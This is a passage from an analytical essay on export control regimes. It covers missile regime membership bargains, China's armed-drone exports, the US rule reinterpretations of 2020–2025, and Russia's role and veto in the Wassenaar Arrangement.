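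Russia joined in August 1995 and kept its long-range missiles. According to the Takshashila Institution's *India Russia Space Cooperation*, India received seven engines and a ground unit but no technology transfer. But Bowen cites reports that Russia had continued the technology transfers during 1993 and completed 60 to 80 per cent of them, so the settlement may have held back much less than intended.

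Other leaks followed. In late 1995, Jordanian officials intercepted a shipment to Iraq of gyroscopes from Russian submarine missiles. Plans and parts for a missile with a 2,000-kilometre range reached Iran. In 1996, less than a year after Russia joined, Armenia received eight Scud launchers and at least 24 missiles. The Russian government denied involvement, and an American investigation concluded that Moscow had not approved the shipment to Iraq.

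Zaborsky argues that the rewards were too small and did not target the military factories, which still had missiles to sell and few other customers. Koptev's $600 million could not influence a manufacturer that received none of it. Membership had also removed a deterrent, because American law exempted members from most missile sanctions.

### Ukraine, South Korea and India

The United States normally insisted that new members without recognised nuclear-weapon status give up their own Category I missiles, not just stop exporting them.

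Ukraine had inherited Soviet factories that could make intercontinental missiles, as well as a stock of Scuds. In 1994 it promised to follow the regime's guidelines, but it wanted to join on the same terms as Russia and refused to give up its right to build missiles with ranges of up to 500 kilometres. Reports in 1996 linked Ukrainian entities to a missile sale to Libya worth about $500 million. In theory, Ukraine could have lost more than $1 billion in American aid over such a sale, but its government thought sanctions unlikely after seeing how Washington treated Russia and China.

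The United States had also given Ukraine its main reward early. An agreement in February 1996 allowed Ukraine up to five satellite launches through 2001, and another 11 for Sea Launch, a joint venture with American, Russian and Norwegian companies. Ukrainian officials pointed out that they had won their space deals without joining the regime, and they expected little more from membership. In 1998 the United States made an exception and let Ukraine join while keeping its Scuds.

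South Korea wanted to join partly so that it could build longer-range missiles. In 1979 it had agreed to a limit of 180 kilometres in exchange for American components. It now wanted a 300-kilometre limit to deter North Korea, and freedom to develop civilian rockets. The United States insisted on full openness about the programme and worried about how China, Japan and North Korea would react. South Korea joined in 2001 with the 300-kilometre limit. The United States agreed to 800 kilometres in 2012 and lifted its remaining limits in 2021. The two allies agreed these later changes between themselves, because the regime restricts what members export, not what they build for themselves.

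| Country | Joined | Demand | Reward | Threat or penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1993 | End Condor II and surrender its parts | Computers, nuclear and guidance technology; US sponsorship | Loss of US credits | No missile or launcher |
| South Africa | 1995 | End the satellite launcher | Easier access to dual-use goods | Sanctions on Armscor | No launcher |
| Brazil | 1995 | End missile projects; pass an export law | Possible help with the VLS | Technology embargo | Kept its launcher, still unfinished |
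| Russia | 1995 | Withhold engine technology from India | Satellite launches; space station work | Sanctions, with more to follow | Kept its missiles; leaks continued |
| Ukraine | 1998 | Give up Scuds; control exports | Satellite launches | Possible loss of US aid | Kept its Scuds |
| South Korea | 2001 | Limit missile range; be open about the programme | Range limit raised to 300 km | Delay in joining | Later freed of all US limits |

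India got the best terms of any country that the regime had once targeted. It had long condemned the regime as discriminatory, but in 2008 it promised to follow the guidelines. It applied to join in June 2015, and Italy blocked the application that October because India had arrested two Italian servicemen in a case unrelated to missiles. India joined in June 2016 without giving up any of its own missiles. None of the nine other countries that applied in 2015 got in that year.

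*The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) compares India's terms to those of the United States, Britain, France and Russia, which also kept their missile arsenals when they joined. These terms make sense if the aim is to reduce the spread of missile technology to other countries, because a missile that India keeps for itself doesn't supply anyone else. They are harder to defend to South Africa, which had to give up even a satellite launcher.

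India's position as a buyer has also changed. Business Today's *Game-changer for ISRO* reports that in December 2025 Russia agreed to transfer all the technology for its RD-191M rocket engine to the Indian space agency. In 1993 the United States had made Russia withhold the know-how for a different kind of engine from the same agency. Both countries were members of the regime by the time of the new deal, though Russia might have agreed to it even if India had stayed out.

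### Israel and China outside the regime

Adherence was valuable because a 1990 American law exempted recognised adherents from the sanctions it imposed when one outsider sold controlled goods to another. The United States decided whom to recognise, usually after reaching an agreement with the country concerned. Other members had their own tests, so they might not recognise an adherent that the United States did.

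Israel had transferred missile technology to South Africa, and the United States threatened to punish the Israeli entities involved and to reduce its defence business with others. The threat was serious because Israel relied on American arms for its military advantage over its neighbours. Israel agreed to follow the regime's guidelines from 1992 and ended its missile work with South Africa. It escaped the sanctions that hit Armscor and kept its own missiles.

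The same approach worked less well with China. In 1988, China was revealed to have sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,700 kilometres. The United States imposed sanctions in 1991 over sales of M-11 technology to Pakistan and lifted them after China gave a written pledge in 1992. It imposed them again in 1993 and lifted them after another pledge in 1994. Washington kept seeking much the same promise, and China made further pledges in 1998 and 2000.

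Launching American satellites was a reward for China too. A 1995 agreement allowed China 15 launches through 2001, but a Chinese rocket carrying an Intelsat satellite crashed in February 1996, and several customers cancelled. The intended reward for restraint thus shrank for reasons unrelated to China's exports. Chinese officials also thought the rules were unfair because they covered the missiles China sold but not the combat aircraft the United States sold, which could carry the same warheads.

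China published a control list in 2002 that closely matched the regime's, but the members did not accept its 2004 application because Chinese companies were still supplying missile programmes abroad. The Arms Control Association describes this as a rejection, but Spector wrote in 2018 that the application was still under review. Under the consensus rule, an application can remain undecided indefinitely, and China is outside the regime on either account.

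By 2004, China had stopped selling complete missile systems, which was a large part of what members wanted, but its companies were still selling components. According to Spector, American officials said for years that China was committed to controls but could not enforce them across so many companies. If so, membership would have helped mainly by giving Chinese officials better intelligence. If the government was tolerating the sales, it could have used that intelligence to protect its companies and its vote to block tighter rules. Russia's record after 1995 gave members little reason to expect that joining would solve the problem.

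### What went on leaking

By January 1993, according to Bowen, North Korea was the only country still willing to export complete missiles in violation of the guidelines. It supplied Iran and Syria with Scuds and the means to make them, and sent Egypt parts and technology in 1996. The United States punished the buyers and sellers, but North Korea was already under a broad embargo, and missiles were among its main sources of foreign currency. American negotiators began talks with North Korea in 1996, taking an approach closer to the bargains with other suppliers, but made little progress over the next year and a half.

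North Korea was in the same position as the last outsider in the worked example. When Russia was still outside the regime, the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* similarly argued that stricter enforcement among members would mainly increase the profits of suppliers in Russia, North Korea and China.

Chinese companies kept selling components. The United States sanctioned Chinese firms over missile exports to Iran in 2003 and 2004, and over support for North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes as late as 2017. Spector adds that Iran and North Korea also helped each other in secret, largely beyond the reach of ordinary controls. The UN Security Council has banned missile-related transfers to North Korea, using the regime's list to define what is covered, and the ban binds even countries that never joined the regime.

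These leaks greatly helped a few determined programmes, but most countries still have neither weapons of mass destruction nor missiles in the regime's main class. Spector credits the regime with much of this restraint, but acknowledges that changes of government, the Soviet collapse and the wish for closer ties with the West also contributed.

Formal commitments to the regime can inspire too much confidence. A 1995 US intelligence estimate assumed that countries with intercontinental missiles would not sell them, because all had joined the regime or promised to follow its guidelines. An outside panel led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, judged that the estimate put "too much of a burden" on a voluntary arrangement.

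### Members that supply nothing

If the regime was meant to bring in suppliers, most members should have been making missiles or important parts for them when they joined. The seven founders took part because they were major suppliers of the technology. Of the 28 later members, seven had built or were developing ballistic missiles or satellite launchers: Argentina, Brazil, India, Russia, South Africa, South Korea and Ukraine. Argentina and South Africa had abandoned theirs by the time they joined, and Brazil had kept only its launcher, so four were still making missiles. Firms in another four countries, Austria, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, had worked on Argentina's Condor missiles.

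That makes 15 of 35 members, or 16 if Brazil's launcher is counted. The count is rough and probably too low, because it leaves out countries that made only smaller missiles or whose firms supplied parts without attracting attention. But many such countries would have to be added before members like Iceland and Luxembourg became a small minority.

*Do Export Control Regimes Have Members They Really Need?*, a 2004 article from the University of Georgia, used the missile and nuclear regimes as case studies. It found that many members had nothing to export and no relevant programmes, even civilian ones. It argued that mixing suppliers and non-suppliers had become counterproductive in groups that decide by consensus, and recommended admitting only active exporters.

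The proposal would reduce the number of vetoes, but not necessarily the ones that have caused the most trouble. Italy, which blocked India's admission in 2015, was a founding member with a missile industry. Beck and colleagues single out Russia, a major exporter, for obstructing agreement on stricter controls. Applying the rule to existing members would also be difficult, because those due to leave could block the decision.

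The rule would also exclude transit points. In the 1990s, buyers routed missile technology through Cyprus, Dubai, Hong Kong, Malta and Singapore, all of them outside the regime. Ireland and New Zealand said they had joined partly to avoid becoming transit points themselves.

But a transit country can inspect cargo without having a vote in the regime. In 1996 the United States hosted a seminar on transit controls for seven countries outside the regime, and members agreed to give such countries practical help. Since 2014, governments have also been able to formally declare their adherence by writing to the regime's contact point in France, as Estonia, Latvia and Kazakhstan have done. For a transit country with good customs officers and no missile industry, adherence probably provides most of the benefit of membership, as long as members warn its officials about suspect shipments.

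The case for admitting future producers is stronger than the case for admitting only active exporters, which would keep a country out until it had customers to lose. South Korea joined while its missiles were still short-range and before it became a large arms exporter. India, which members had once tried to stop from buying missile technology, was becoming a seller when it joined. Members could bring in such suppliers sooner by judging applicants on what they could produce within ten years, but members would have to agree on a forecast, and applicants would have an incentive to exaggerate their plans.

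## How Chinese armed drones changed the missile regime's rules

The missile regime's thresholds apply to drones as well as rockets. This became a problem in the 2010s, when many militaries wanted armed drones. The United States made the most advanced ones but sold them to almost no other countries. China, whose application to join the regime had failed, sold similar aircraft to more than a dozen countries.

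### Why a Reaper counts as a missile

The best-known American armed drone, the MQ-9 Reaper, resembles a slow aircraft. It can circle for hours, fire its weapons and return to base. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) explains that in 1987 most drones flew one-way missions as targets for testing missiles, or made very short surveillance flights. Grouping them with cruise missiles was reasonable then. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) dates the inclusion of drones to 1992, when members widened the regime's purpose from nuclear weapons to include chemical and biological ones.

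Category I covers any drone that meets the thresholds, even if it carries only cameras and small guided bombs. Crewed aircraft are exempt however much they carry. This produced some odd results. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2018*, SIPRI's annual summary (Wezeman, Fleurant and colleagues, 2019), records that between 2014 and 2018 the United States delivered 56 combat aircraft to Saudi Arabia and 124 short-range ballistic missiles to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but no armed drones to either. The missiles presumably carried too light a warhead to reach Category I.

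American officials could still approve exports of Category I drones on "rare occasions", and did for close allies. Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists France, Germany, Italy and Britain, all members of the regime, as recipients. Even France at one point needed American permission to arm its Reapers.

Apart from the regime's rules, American policy from 2015 required buyers to obey international humanitarian and human rights law, and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. Some requests to buy would probably have failed on those grounds alone.

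### What China sold

China exported 10 armed drones to two countries in 2009–13 and 153 to 13 countries in 2014–18, according to Wezeman and colleagues. The later buyers included Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Over the same ten years, the United States delivered eight armed drones, all to Britain.

China exported 181 drones from 2008 to 2018, of which 163 could carry weapons, according to CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*, which draws on SIPRI's database. The main buyers' shares of the 181 work out at about 40 aircraft for the UAE, 35 for Saudi Arabia, 28 for Egypt and 25 for Pakistan. *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* (Einhorn, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the UAE used Chinese drones in Libya's civil war, Egypt used them against rebels in Sinai, and Saudi-led forces used them in Yemen.

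It is hard to say how many of these sales the United States had turned down, because governments seldom announce the arms requests they refuse, and a buyer that expects a refusal may never ask. The UAE is the clearest case among the large buyers, since Reuters (2025) names it among the countries that had struggled to acquire the best American drones.

China's drones were also cheaper, and China attached fewer conditions to their use. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, said that China does not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies". A buyer that disliked American conditions might have chosen China even if Washington had been willing to sell.

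China says that it follows the regime's guidelines and that the drones it exports fall just below Category I. The Congressional Research Service notes that press and expert reports nevertheless name China as an exporter of Category I drones. Membership could have restricted China's sales more if the reports are right. China would then have had to start from a strong presumption against some of the sales, whereas on its own account it would only have had to judge each sale case by case and consult when another member had refused.

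### What the study of drone buyers found

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann examined who seeks and obtains armed drones in a statistical study, *Who's Prone to Drone?*. Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had them. Another 18 countries acquired them between 2011 and 2019, the period in which China became a major supplier. The authors' summary, which Majalla reprinted, reports that 11 of the 18 bought from China, and that nine of those 11 were not democracies when they first acquired the drones. The United States supplied only one of the 18, France. (Britain, which received American drones in the same years, already had some.)

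Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in this period. They were also over four times as likely to pursue them after China entered the market, according to ThePrint. The gap in pursuit suggests that non-democracies acquired armed drones more often partly because more of them tried, not only because they found it easier to succeed. More may have tried because they now had a supplier likely to sell to them.

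The timing fits the paper's explanation that China opened the market to governments the United States would not supply, but it can't prove it. Wars in Libya, Syria and Yemen also gave several undemocratic governments in the region new reasons to want armed drones after 2011. Researchers can adjust for threats and wealth where they can measure them, but anything else that raised demand among non-democracies at about the same time would look much like an effect of China's entry. The earlier period is also a weak basis for comparison, because only three countries had armed drones then and all three were democracies.

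The record of sales is firmer evidence, since it shows that China supplied most of the new owners. It doesn't show what those buyers would have done without China, and some might have waited, built their own drones or found another seller. The totals also count countries rather than aircraft, so a government with two drones counts as much as the UAE with 40.

### Turkey's smaller drones

Turkey, one of those other sellers, had been a member of the regime since 1997. Its most successful armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, is too small to carry 500 kilograms. A drone that can fly 300 kilometres with a lighter load belongs in Category II, so Turkey could approve exports case by case without breaking any rule.

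According to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), Chinese exports of larger armed drones tailed off after Turkey took over the market. Azerbaijan used Turkish drones against Armenia in 2020, and Ukraine was flying Turkish TB2s when Russia invaded in February 2022.

Admitting China would not have restricted these sales. Members would have had to lower the payload threshold, which required Turkey to agree to limit one of its most successful exports. A lower threshold would also have covered drones that other members wanted to sell, at a time when the United States was trying to relax the rules.

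### Three American reinterpretations

The United States first tried to get the other members to agree to change the rules. It presented a paper in 2017 and a detailed proposal in March 2018. The proposal would have moved some slower drones into Category II, with an agreed method for measuring their speed. Cruise missiles and production plants would have stayed under the existing rules. American officials revised the proposal repeatedly to meet objections, but it never won consensus.

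In July 2020 the Trump administration stopped waiting and changed its own interpretation of the guidelines, while the regime's text stayed the same. Two more changes followed in 2025.

| Date | Systems affected | New American approach | What stayed in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Selected Category I drones slower than 800 km/h | Judge them as Category II | Rules for faster drones and cruise missiles |
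| January 2025 | Category I missiles, drones and space launchers for certain partners | Allow more flexibility in case-by-case decisions | Presumption of denial; no transfer of complete production plants |
| September 2025 | Large military drones | Review them like crewed fighter aircraft | Rules for missiles |

The 2020 change covered the Reaper, its predecessor the Predator, and the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. The administration soon notified Congress of armed drone sales to Taiwan and the UAE. But the policy achieved less than its supporters had hoped. In *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Tom Karako blames the State Department's non-proliferation offices, which wrote the detailed guidance and added delays and conditions. Five years later, Reuters still listed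 the UAE among frustrated customers.

President Biden kept the 2020 policy and added to it with a memorandum in his last weeks in office. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the memorandum applied to missiles as well as drones, but only for partners with strong export controls. Karako thinks it arguably went further than either of the Trump administration's changes, though he is unsure whether officials have put it into practice.

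The September 2025 change removed the presumption of denial for large drones. An American official told Reuters that the United States would become the leading drone supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100 MQ-9s (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Saudi Arabia already had Chinese drones, so its request suggests that it did not consider them a full substitute for the MQ-9. The Washington Institute (2025) supported the change but noted that the administration had not set clear principles for which drones it would export or to whom.

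### Competing for the sale or setting a precedent

When an outsider made a controlled item, CoCom's members had to either decontrol the item or bring the outsider in. With drones, the United States chose something close to decontrol. It accepted that the buyers would get armed drones and tried to make the sales itself.

Karako makes the fullest case for this. In 1987 the United States and its allies had a large enough technological lead that their refusals to sell made a difference. Since then, he argues, refusals have encouraged drone industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel, and opened the market to China. China's drones come without the restrictions on use that the United States imposes. An American supplier can monitor how a customer uses its drones, and can cut off spare parts and ammunition if the customer breaks its promises. Refusing the sale would give up that influence, as in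 the dual dilemma.

That argument is strong for buyers such as the UAE, which already had dozens of Chinese drones. It is weaker for a country that has no armed drones and would struggle to get them elsewhere. It also depends on Washington being willing to cut off a customer, which is harder when the customer can buy from China again.

The worked example roughly illustrates the trade-off. When a second supplier enters a market that one outsider had to itself, the outsider's profit falls from 2,500 to 1,111, but the buyer gets 67 machines instead of 50. Horowitz and colleagues expected a similar trade-off from the 2020 change. They thought it would reduce the advantage non-democracies had gained, but would probably make armed drones spread faster.

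Critics worry most about what other members will do. In the example, a third supplier that refuses to sell keeps 16.7 machines from the buyer if one of the other two is selling, but only 8.3 if both are. Each government that relaxes its rules therefore makes the others' restraint less useful. Inkstick complains that the case for exporting drones comes down to "if we don't do it, others will", and every other member could make the same argument.

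Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing them for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, which armies were also using more. American policy has since moved in that direction, with the January 2025 memorandum covering missiles. Karako now wants a presumption of approval for both missiles and drones when the buyer is a close ally.

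The fear that drones would themselves become nuclear or chemical delivery systems has less support. RAND studies in 2014 and 2018 played down the risk that buyers would convert drones into cruise missiles.

Alberque and Wright predicted in 2021 that the American reinterpretations would probably start a wider move by members away from the presumption of denial. In August 2026 the United States also relaxed its controls on smaller dual-use drones. CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026) reports that the new rule raised one endurance threshold from 30 minutes to three hours, while tightening controls on exports to some countries under sanctions or embargoes. This doesn't settle whether the prediction was right, because it shows only the United States relaxing its controls further, not other members doing the same.

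In October, China announced tighter controls on some higher-risk drone equipment and simpler procedures for products in wide civilian use, according to *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The revised rules, due to take effect on 18 November, also refer to an endurance of three hours. A country outside the regime can therefore tighten its own controls without joining, but it can also relax them without consulting anyone.

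By then Reapers made up little of the largest drone flows. *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports SIPRI data in which the United States and Iran together account for 86 per cent of military drone exports in 2022–25. The American exports can't have been mainly large armed drones, because Washington had been withholding those from Ukraine for fear that Russia would capture the technology. Iran's main customer, Russia, belongs to the missile regime, but the regime's rules restrict only members' exports, not their purchases.

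## What admitting Russia cost the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom existed mainly to keep technology from the Soviet Union, but the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 with Russia as a founding member. Thirty years later, Russia is blocking additions to the regime's control lists, and many other members are adopting those controls anyway.

In *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, Lipson (1999) traces the change to November 1993, when CoCom's members agreed to close it and create a broader successor. They worried about their companies' competitiveness and thought the United States dominated the group. American officials had also come to see the embargo as an obstacle to market reform in Russia. The 1991 Gulf War had revealed how far Iraq's weapons programmes had advanced, which gave governments a reason to keep some joint controls. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, before its members had agreed on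 a replacement. For more than two years, which some called the "NoCom" period, each government applied the old controls as it saw fit.

### Russia's contracts with Iran

Russia had contracts to supply Iran with submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, and the United States wanted it to give them up before joining the new regime. When Russia refused, American officials reportedly pressed the other governments, at a meeting in December 1994, to go ahead without it. The Europeans would not, because they thought a regime without Russia would be neither effective nor legitimate. They and Japan were also less worried about Iran, and were willing to admit Russia first and settle the arms sales later.

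Both positions had some logic. The United States had the most leverage before Russia joined, because Russia would then have a veto over any new rule aimed at its own sales. But leaving Russia out would not have stopped Russian submarines from reaching Iran, and the regime would have started without one of the world's largest arms exporters.

In a compromise in June 1995, Russia's prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, satisfied the American vice-president, Al Gore, that arms sales to Iran would end within a few years, although Russia would honour the existing contracts that had caused the dispute. The United States then agreed to let Russia take part. Ford describes the concession as a promise not to sell Iran equipment for reprocessing plutonium, and Russia may have promised both. In November 2000 Russia told Washington that it would no longer observe the limit on arms sales to Iran, but it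 remained a member of Wassenaar.

### When to report an undercut

Russia joined the talks less than six months before they were due to finish, so it had little time to influence the rules. At the first plenary, in Vienna in April 1996, it objected to one of them.

Suppose Germany refuses to sell a machine tool to a buyer it distrusts, and Russia later licenses a nearly identical machine for the same buyer. In such cases, the other members wanted Russia to report the licence when it was issued, while there might still be time to discuss the sale. Russia wanted to report only after completing the sale. One delegate said, "We were not able to accept a sham of an organization," and the United States would not set up the regime's secretariat until Russia gave way.

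The meeting ended in deadlock, and delegates feared that another failure would end the project. Frans Engering, the Dutch official who had led the negotiations, stepped aside in frustration. In July, Russia accepted the April text, and 33 countries founded the regime.

The journalist Michael Lelyveld, in a report that Lipson quotes, wrote that Russia's admission nearly killed the group because Moscow insisted on using other countries' refusals as sales leads. A notice of refusal helps a licensing official recognise the same order when it arrives. A salesman can use the same notice to find a customer who has few sellers left and will probably pay more. Making the notices vaguer would not help much, because a notice too vague to help a salesman would also be too vague to help an official.

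There is little evidence that Russia used other members' refusal notices to win sales. The passage Lipson quotes does not identify any such sale, and many Russians suspected instead that the United States was using export control regimes to capture Russia's arms customers. Still, any regime whose members share their refusals runs this risk. A member that undercuts the others can do more damage than an outsider, because it learns of buyers from the notices, while an outsider has to find them itself.

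### From a veto to a notification

| | CoCom | Wassenaar in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 at the end | 33 at the start |
| Target | The Soviet bloc and other Communist countries | None named in the founding text; informally Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea |
| Who decides on a sale | Any member can block it | The exporter's government alone |
| When others learn of it | Before the sale | Within 60 days of the licence, preferably 30, if another member refused an essentially identical item in the past three years |
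| Changes to the control lists | Every member must agree | Every member must agree |

Even the notification rule that Russia accepted gives weak protection. A government that licenses a sale another member has refused has up to 60 days after issuing the licence to notify that member, and an exporter could ship a machine from stock in that time. Lipson notes that the rule works only if the notice leads to real consultation before the sale goes through.

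The wider membership explains some of this weakening. In 1989 J. Michael Cleverley, an American diplomat who had handled CoCom affairs in London, warned that enlargement would leave 30 or 40 countries trying to agree unanimously on every decision. Lipson thinks Wassenaar has no veto over sales partly in order to avoid this. A veto would also have let Russia block American arms sales to the Baltic states, for example, which Washington could hardly have accepted.

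The loss of a common enemy probably mattered more. CoCom's members gave up their veto over one another's sales in March 1994, 15 months before the United States agreed to Russia's participation. By most accounts, Washington had tried to save CoCom by offering to loosen its rules, but disagreement among the members and pressure from Russia and Georgia convinced US officials that the group could not last.

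America's allies also resisted strict rules in the new regime. France and Germany opposed naming targets such as Iran and Iraq. France and Britain opposed extending the members' reports on arms deliveries beyond the categories in the UN's arms register. When members first exchanged information on dual-use exports, in September 1996, only half submitted any, though participation had improved by the following March. Only Russia opposed reporting undercuts, and it eventually gave way.

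Beck (2000), in *Reforming the Multilateral Export Control Regimes*, likewise names France alongside Russia as a country that blocked efforts to strengthen Wassenaar. He points out that CoCom's members had disagreed about how much to control but agreed on which countries the controls should target. Wassenaar's members could not agree on whether Iran was a threat. They also had surplus weapons and underused arms factories, and they supplied most of the arms going to the Middle East. Limiting Wassenaar to the 17 old allies might have made its rules somewhat firmer, but it probably would not have restored CoCom's veto.

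### Russia's veto over the control lists

Wassenaar members cannot veto each other's sales, as CoCom members could, but any one of them can still block a change to the control lists. Suppose that each member independently objects to one proposal in a hundred. The chance that nobody objects to a given proposal is then 84 per cent in a group of 17, 72 per cent in a group of 33 and 66 per cent in today's group of 42. Adding members makes agreement harder, though less so if members share interests and tend to object to the same proposals. But a single hostile member that objects to every proposal reduces the chance to zero in a group of any size.

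Russia has not gone quite that far. Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* reports that Russia has repeatedly vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reported only that work on the lists had "progressed". The lists did change in later years, and SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* finds that all four regimes still made small updates in 2025. In a text accompanying its own list, the European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour for how few changes the regimes made in 2024.

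The other members cannot remove Russia. Beck pointed out in 2000 that the regimes had no formal procedure for expelling a member, and suggested that the United States and others might start new institutions without countries that kept blocking stronger controls. Ford similarly proposed in 2022 that like-minded members form smaller groups alongside the existing regimes.

According to SIPRI, a growing number of countries and the EU have since adopted controls on items that members proposed and discussed in Wassenaar but Russia vetoed. This approach is less formal, but because the countries work from the same proposals, they can set the same technical thresholds, which makes it harder for a buyer refused by one to order from another. Spain, France, Britain and Canada put national controls on quantum computers in 2023 and 2024. In September 2024 the United States imposed controls on quantum computers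 and some chipmaking equipment. It waived its licence requirement for exports of these goods to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other suppliers a modest reward for matching the American rules.

#### The EU's own list

Russia's veto created a legal problem for the EU, because the EU's common control list is meant to follow commitments its members have accepted in the international regimes. If Russia vetoed an item, there was no Wassenaar decision for the EU to follow. Individual EU countries could still control the item, but a buyer might then buy from a manufacturer in one that did not.

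The EU member states got round the veto. On 23 May 2025 they told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission could then treat these as commitments made within the regime, even though the regime as a whole had not agreed to them. The EU's new control list took effect on 15 November 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, it is the first to include items that the regimes had not agreed on, which are numbered in a separate "500" series.

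The practice continued in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the September update combined changes the regimes had agreed in 2025 with additional commitments by EU members. The new entries included some advanced computing chips, equipment for developing and inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, and machines that clean silicon wafers one at a time. The list took effect on 20 November, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade software company AEB.

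An EU country can also require a licence for an item that is not on the common list if another member has put it on its national list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. The Commission published these national lists together in July.

Britain has taken a similar course outside the EU. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) separated changes agreed in the regimes from new controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. It attributed the new controls to Britain's "wider international commitments". The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, and they were due to take effect on 1 December, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

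As a member, Russia can block a Wassenaar entry whether or not it could supply the item. Matching controls work fairly well against its veto on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment because Russia is not an important maker of either. If the countries that do make them adopt the same controls, little of the supply is left uncontrolled. A Russian veto over a type of missile or armoured vehicle would be harder to get round, because Russia could sell the item itself.

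The veto has still caused delay. Six months passed between the EU members' commitments and the common list, after governments had already spent time seeking agreement in Wassenaar. Controls adopted outside Wassenaar also leave out any member that chooses not to copy them. Governments need another way to share refusals as well, since Wassenaar's notification rule applies to items on its own lists. But Russia presumably does not receive refusals shared elsewhere, so they would not give it sales leads.

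### The Australia Group without Russia or China

The Australia Group reaches agreement more easily without Russia and China, but its rules do not bind these two major suppliers. Both countries are parties to the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, so they have promised not to help anyone make them. But the Elcano Royal Institute notes that the treaties do not cover many of the dual-use products on the group's lists. The institute considers limiting membership to like-minded countries less risky where a treaty sets a minimum standard for countries outside the group. Wassenaar has no comparable treaty behind it, so it would lose more without Russia than the Australia Group does.

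Wassenaar might not work as smoothly as the Australia Group even if Russia left. The Nuclear Suppliers Group includes both Russia and China, yet in 2025 it agreed on changes to its dual-use list, including the entry for turboexpanders. Its members have disagreed sharply over India, but having rivals in the group has not stopped its technical work.

Ford argues that countries with nuclear weapons can be enemies and still want to keep others from acquiring them, whereas rivals want to deny conventional technology to each other. Beck thinks treaties may explain why the nuclear and chemical regimes work better than the missile regime and Wassenaar. Lipson emphasises the stronger norms against weapons of mass destruction.

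The missile regime helps distinguish between these explanations. It covers the means of delivering such weapons, so it should benefit from the norms against them, but it has no treaty behind it. Beck nevertheless groups it with Wassenaar as one of the less effective regimes, which supports his explanation over Lipson's. It fits Ford's too, because countries now use missiles and drones heavily in conventional war. On either view, some of the Australia Group's success is probably due to its subject, so Russia's departure alone would not make Wassenaar as effective.

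### Did norms matter more than supply?

The Europeans argued for admitting Russia both because it was an important supplier and for the sake of the regime's legitimacy. Lipson argues that ideas about legitimacy, meaning how a responsible country behaves and which community it belongs to, explain Wassenaar better than power or self-interest alone.

He reaches this view by comparing other explanations with what happened. After the Soviet Union collapsed, governments founded a successor to CoCom that was nearly twice as large, without agreeing on whom it was meant to restrain. If governments cooperated only against a shared threat, CoCom should have disappeared without a successor. If a dominant United States had imposed the new regime, the rules should have been closer to what Washington wanted.

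Bargaining explains more, because many countries wanted access to Western technology. But Lipson finds that the members disagreed about what kind of problem they were solving. The Americans worried about cheating and wanted monitoring and enforcement. The Europeans thought the main problem was mismatched national rules, and that punishing members would make cooperation harder. A theory that takes governments' aims as given cannot explain where these views came from. Lipson therefore looks to the spread of norms after the Cold War, when controlling sensitive exports and joining international institutions became part of being a respectable state.

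Russia's admission is a poor test of this argument, because founders seeking suppliers and founders seeking to build a community would both have wanted Russia to join. China is a better test. It was a growing arms exporter, and in 1994 Engering had a mandate to open talks with it about joining later. Japan hoped China would be a founding member, but the United States did not expect this, and China stayed out. If the founders had cared mainly about supply, we would expect them to have tried harder to include China. Ford attributes China's absence to its human rights record and its sales to pariah states, which fits an explanation based on conduct and values. Bulgaria's experience fits the same explanation. It had large stocks of surplus weapons to sell, but the members first turned it down, and it had to lobby for admission.

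The norms explanation does less to explain why countries wanted to join. Lipson cites work by Michael Beck finding that Russia's early cooperation on export controls came largely from a wish to belong to the liberal West. In his 2000 article, however, Beck argued that Russia and many East European countries had joined the regimes for the trade benefits. A government may want both to join the West and to buy its computers. When South Korea joined Wassenaar, one of its officials openly cited the trade benefits, saying that membership would stimulate strategic exports and the exchange of advanced technology, including supercomputers.

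Based on this explanation, Lipson suggested that it might be worth admitting countries with imperfect records, because working with other members' officials could gradually change what those countries wanted. Russia has now had 30 years of such contact, yet it uses its vote to obstruct the other members. Its cooperation may well have faded because it stopped identifying with the West, as a defender of the theory could argue, but that would mean membership failed to preserve the identity on which cooperation was supposed to depend.

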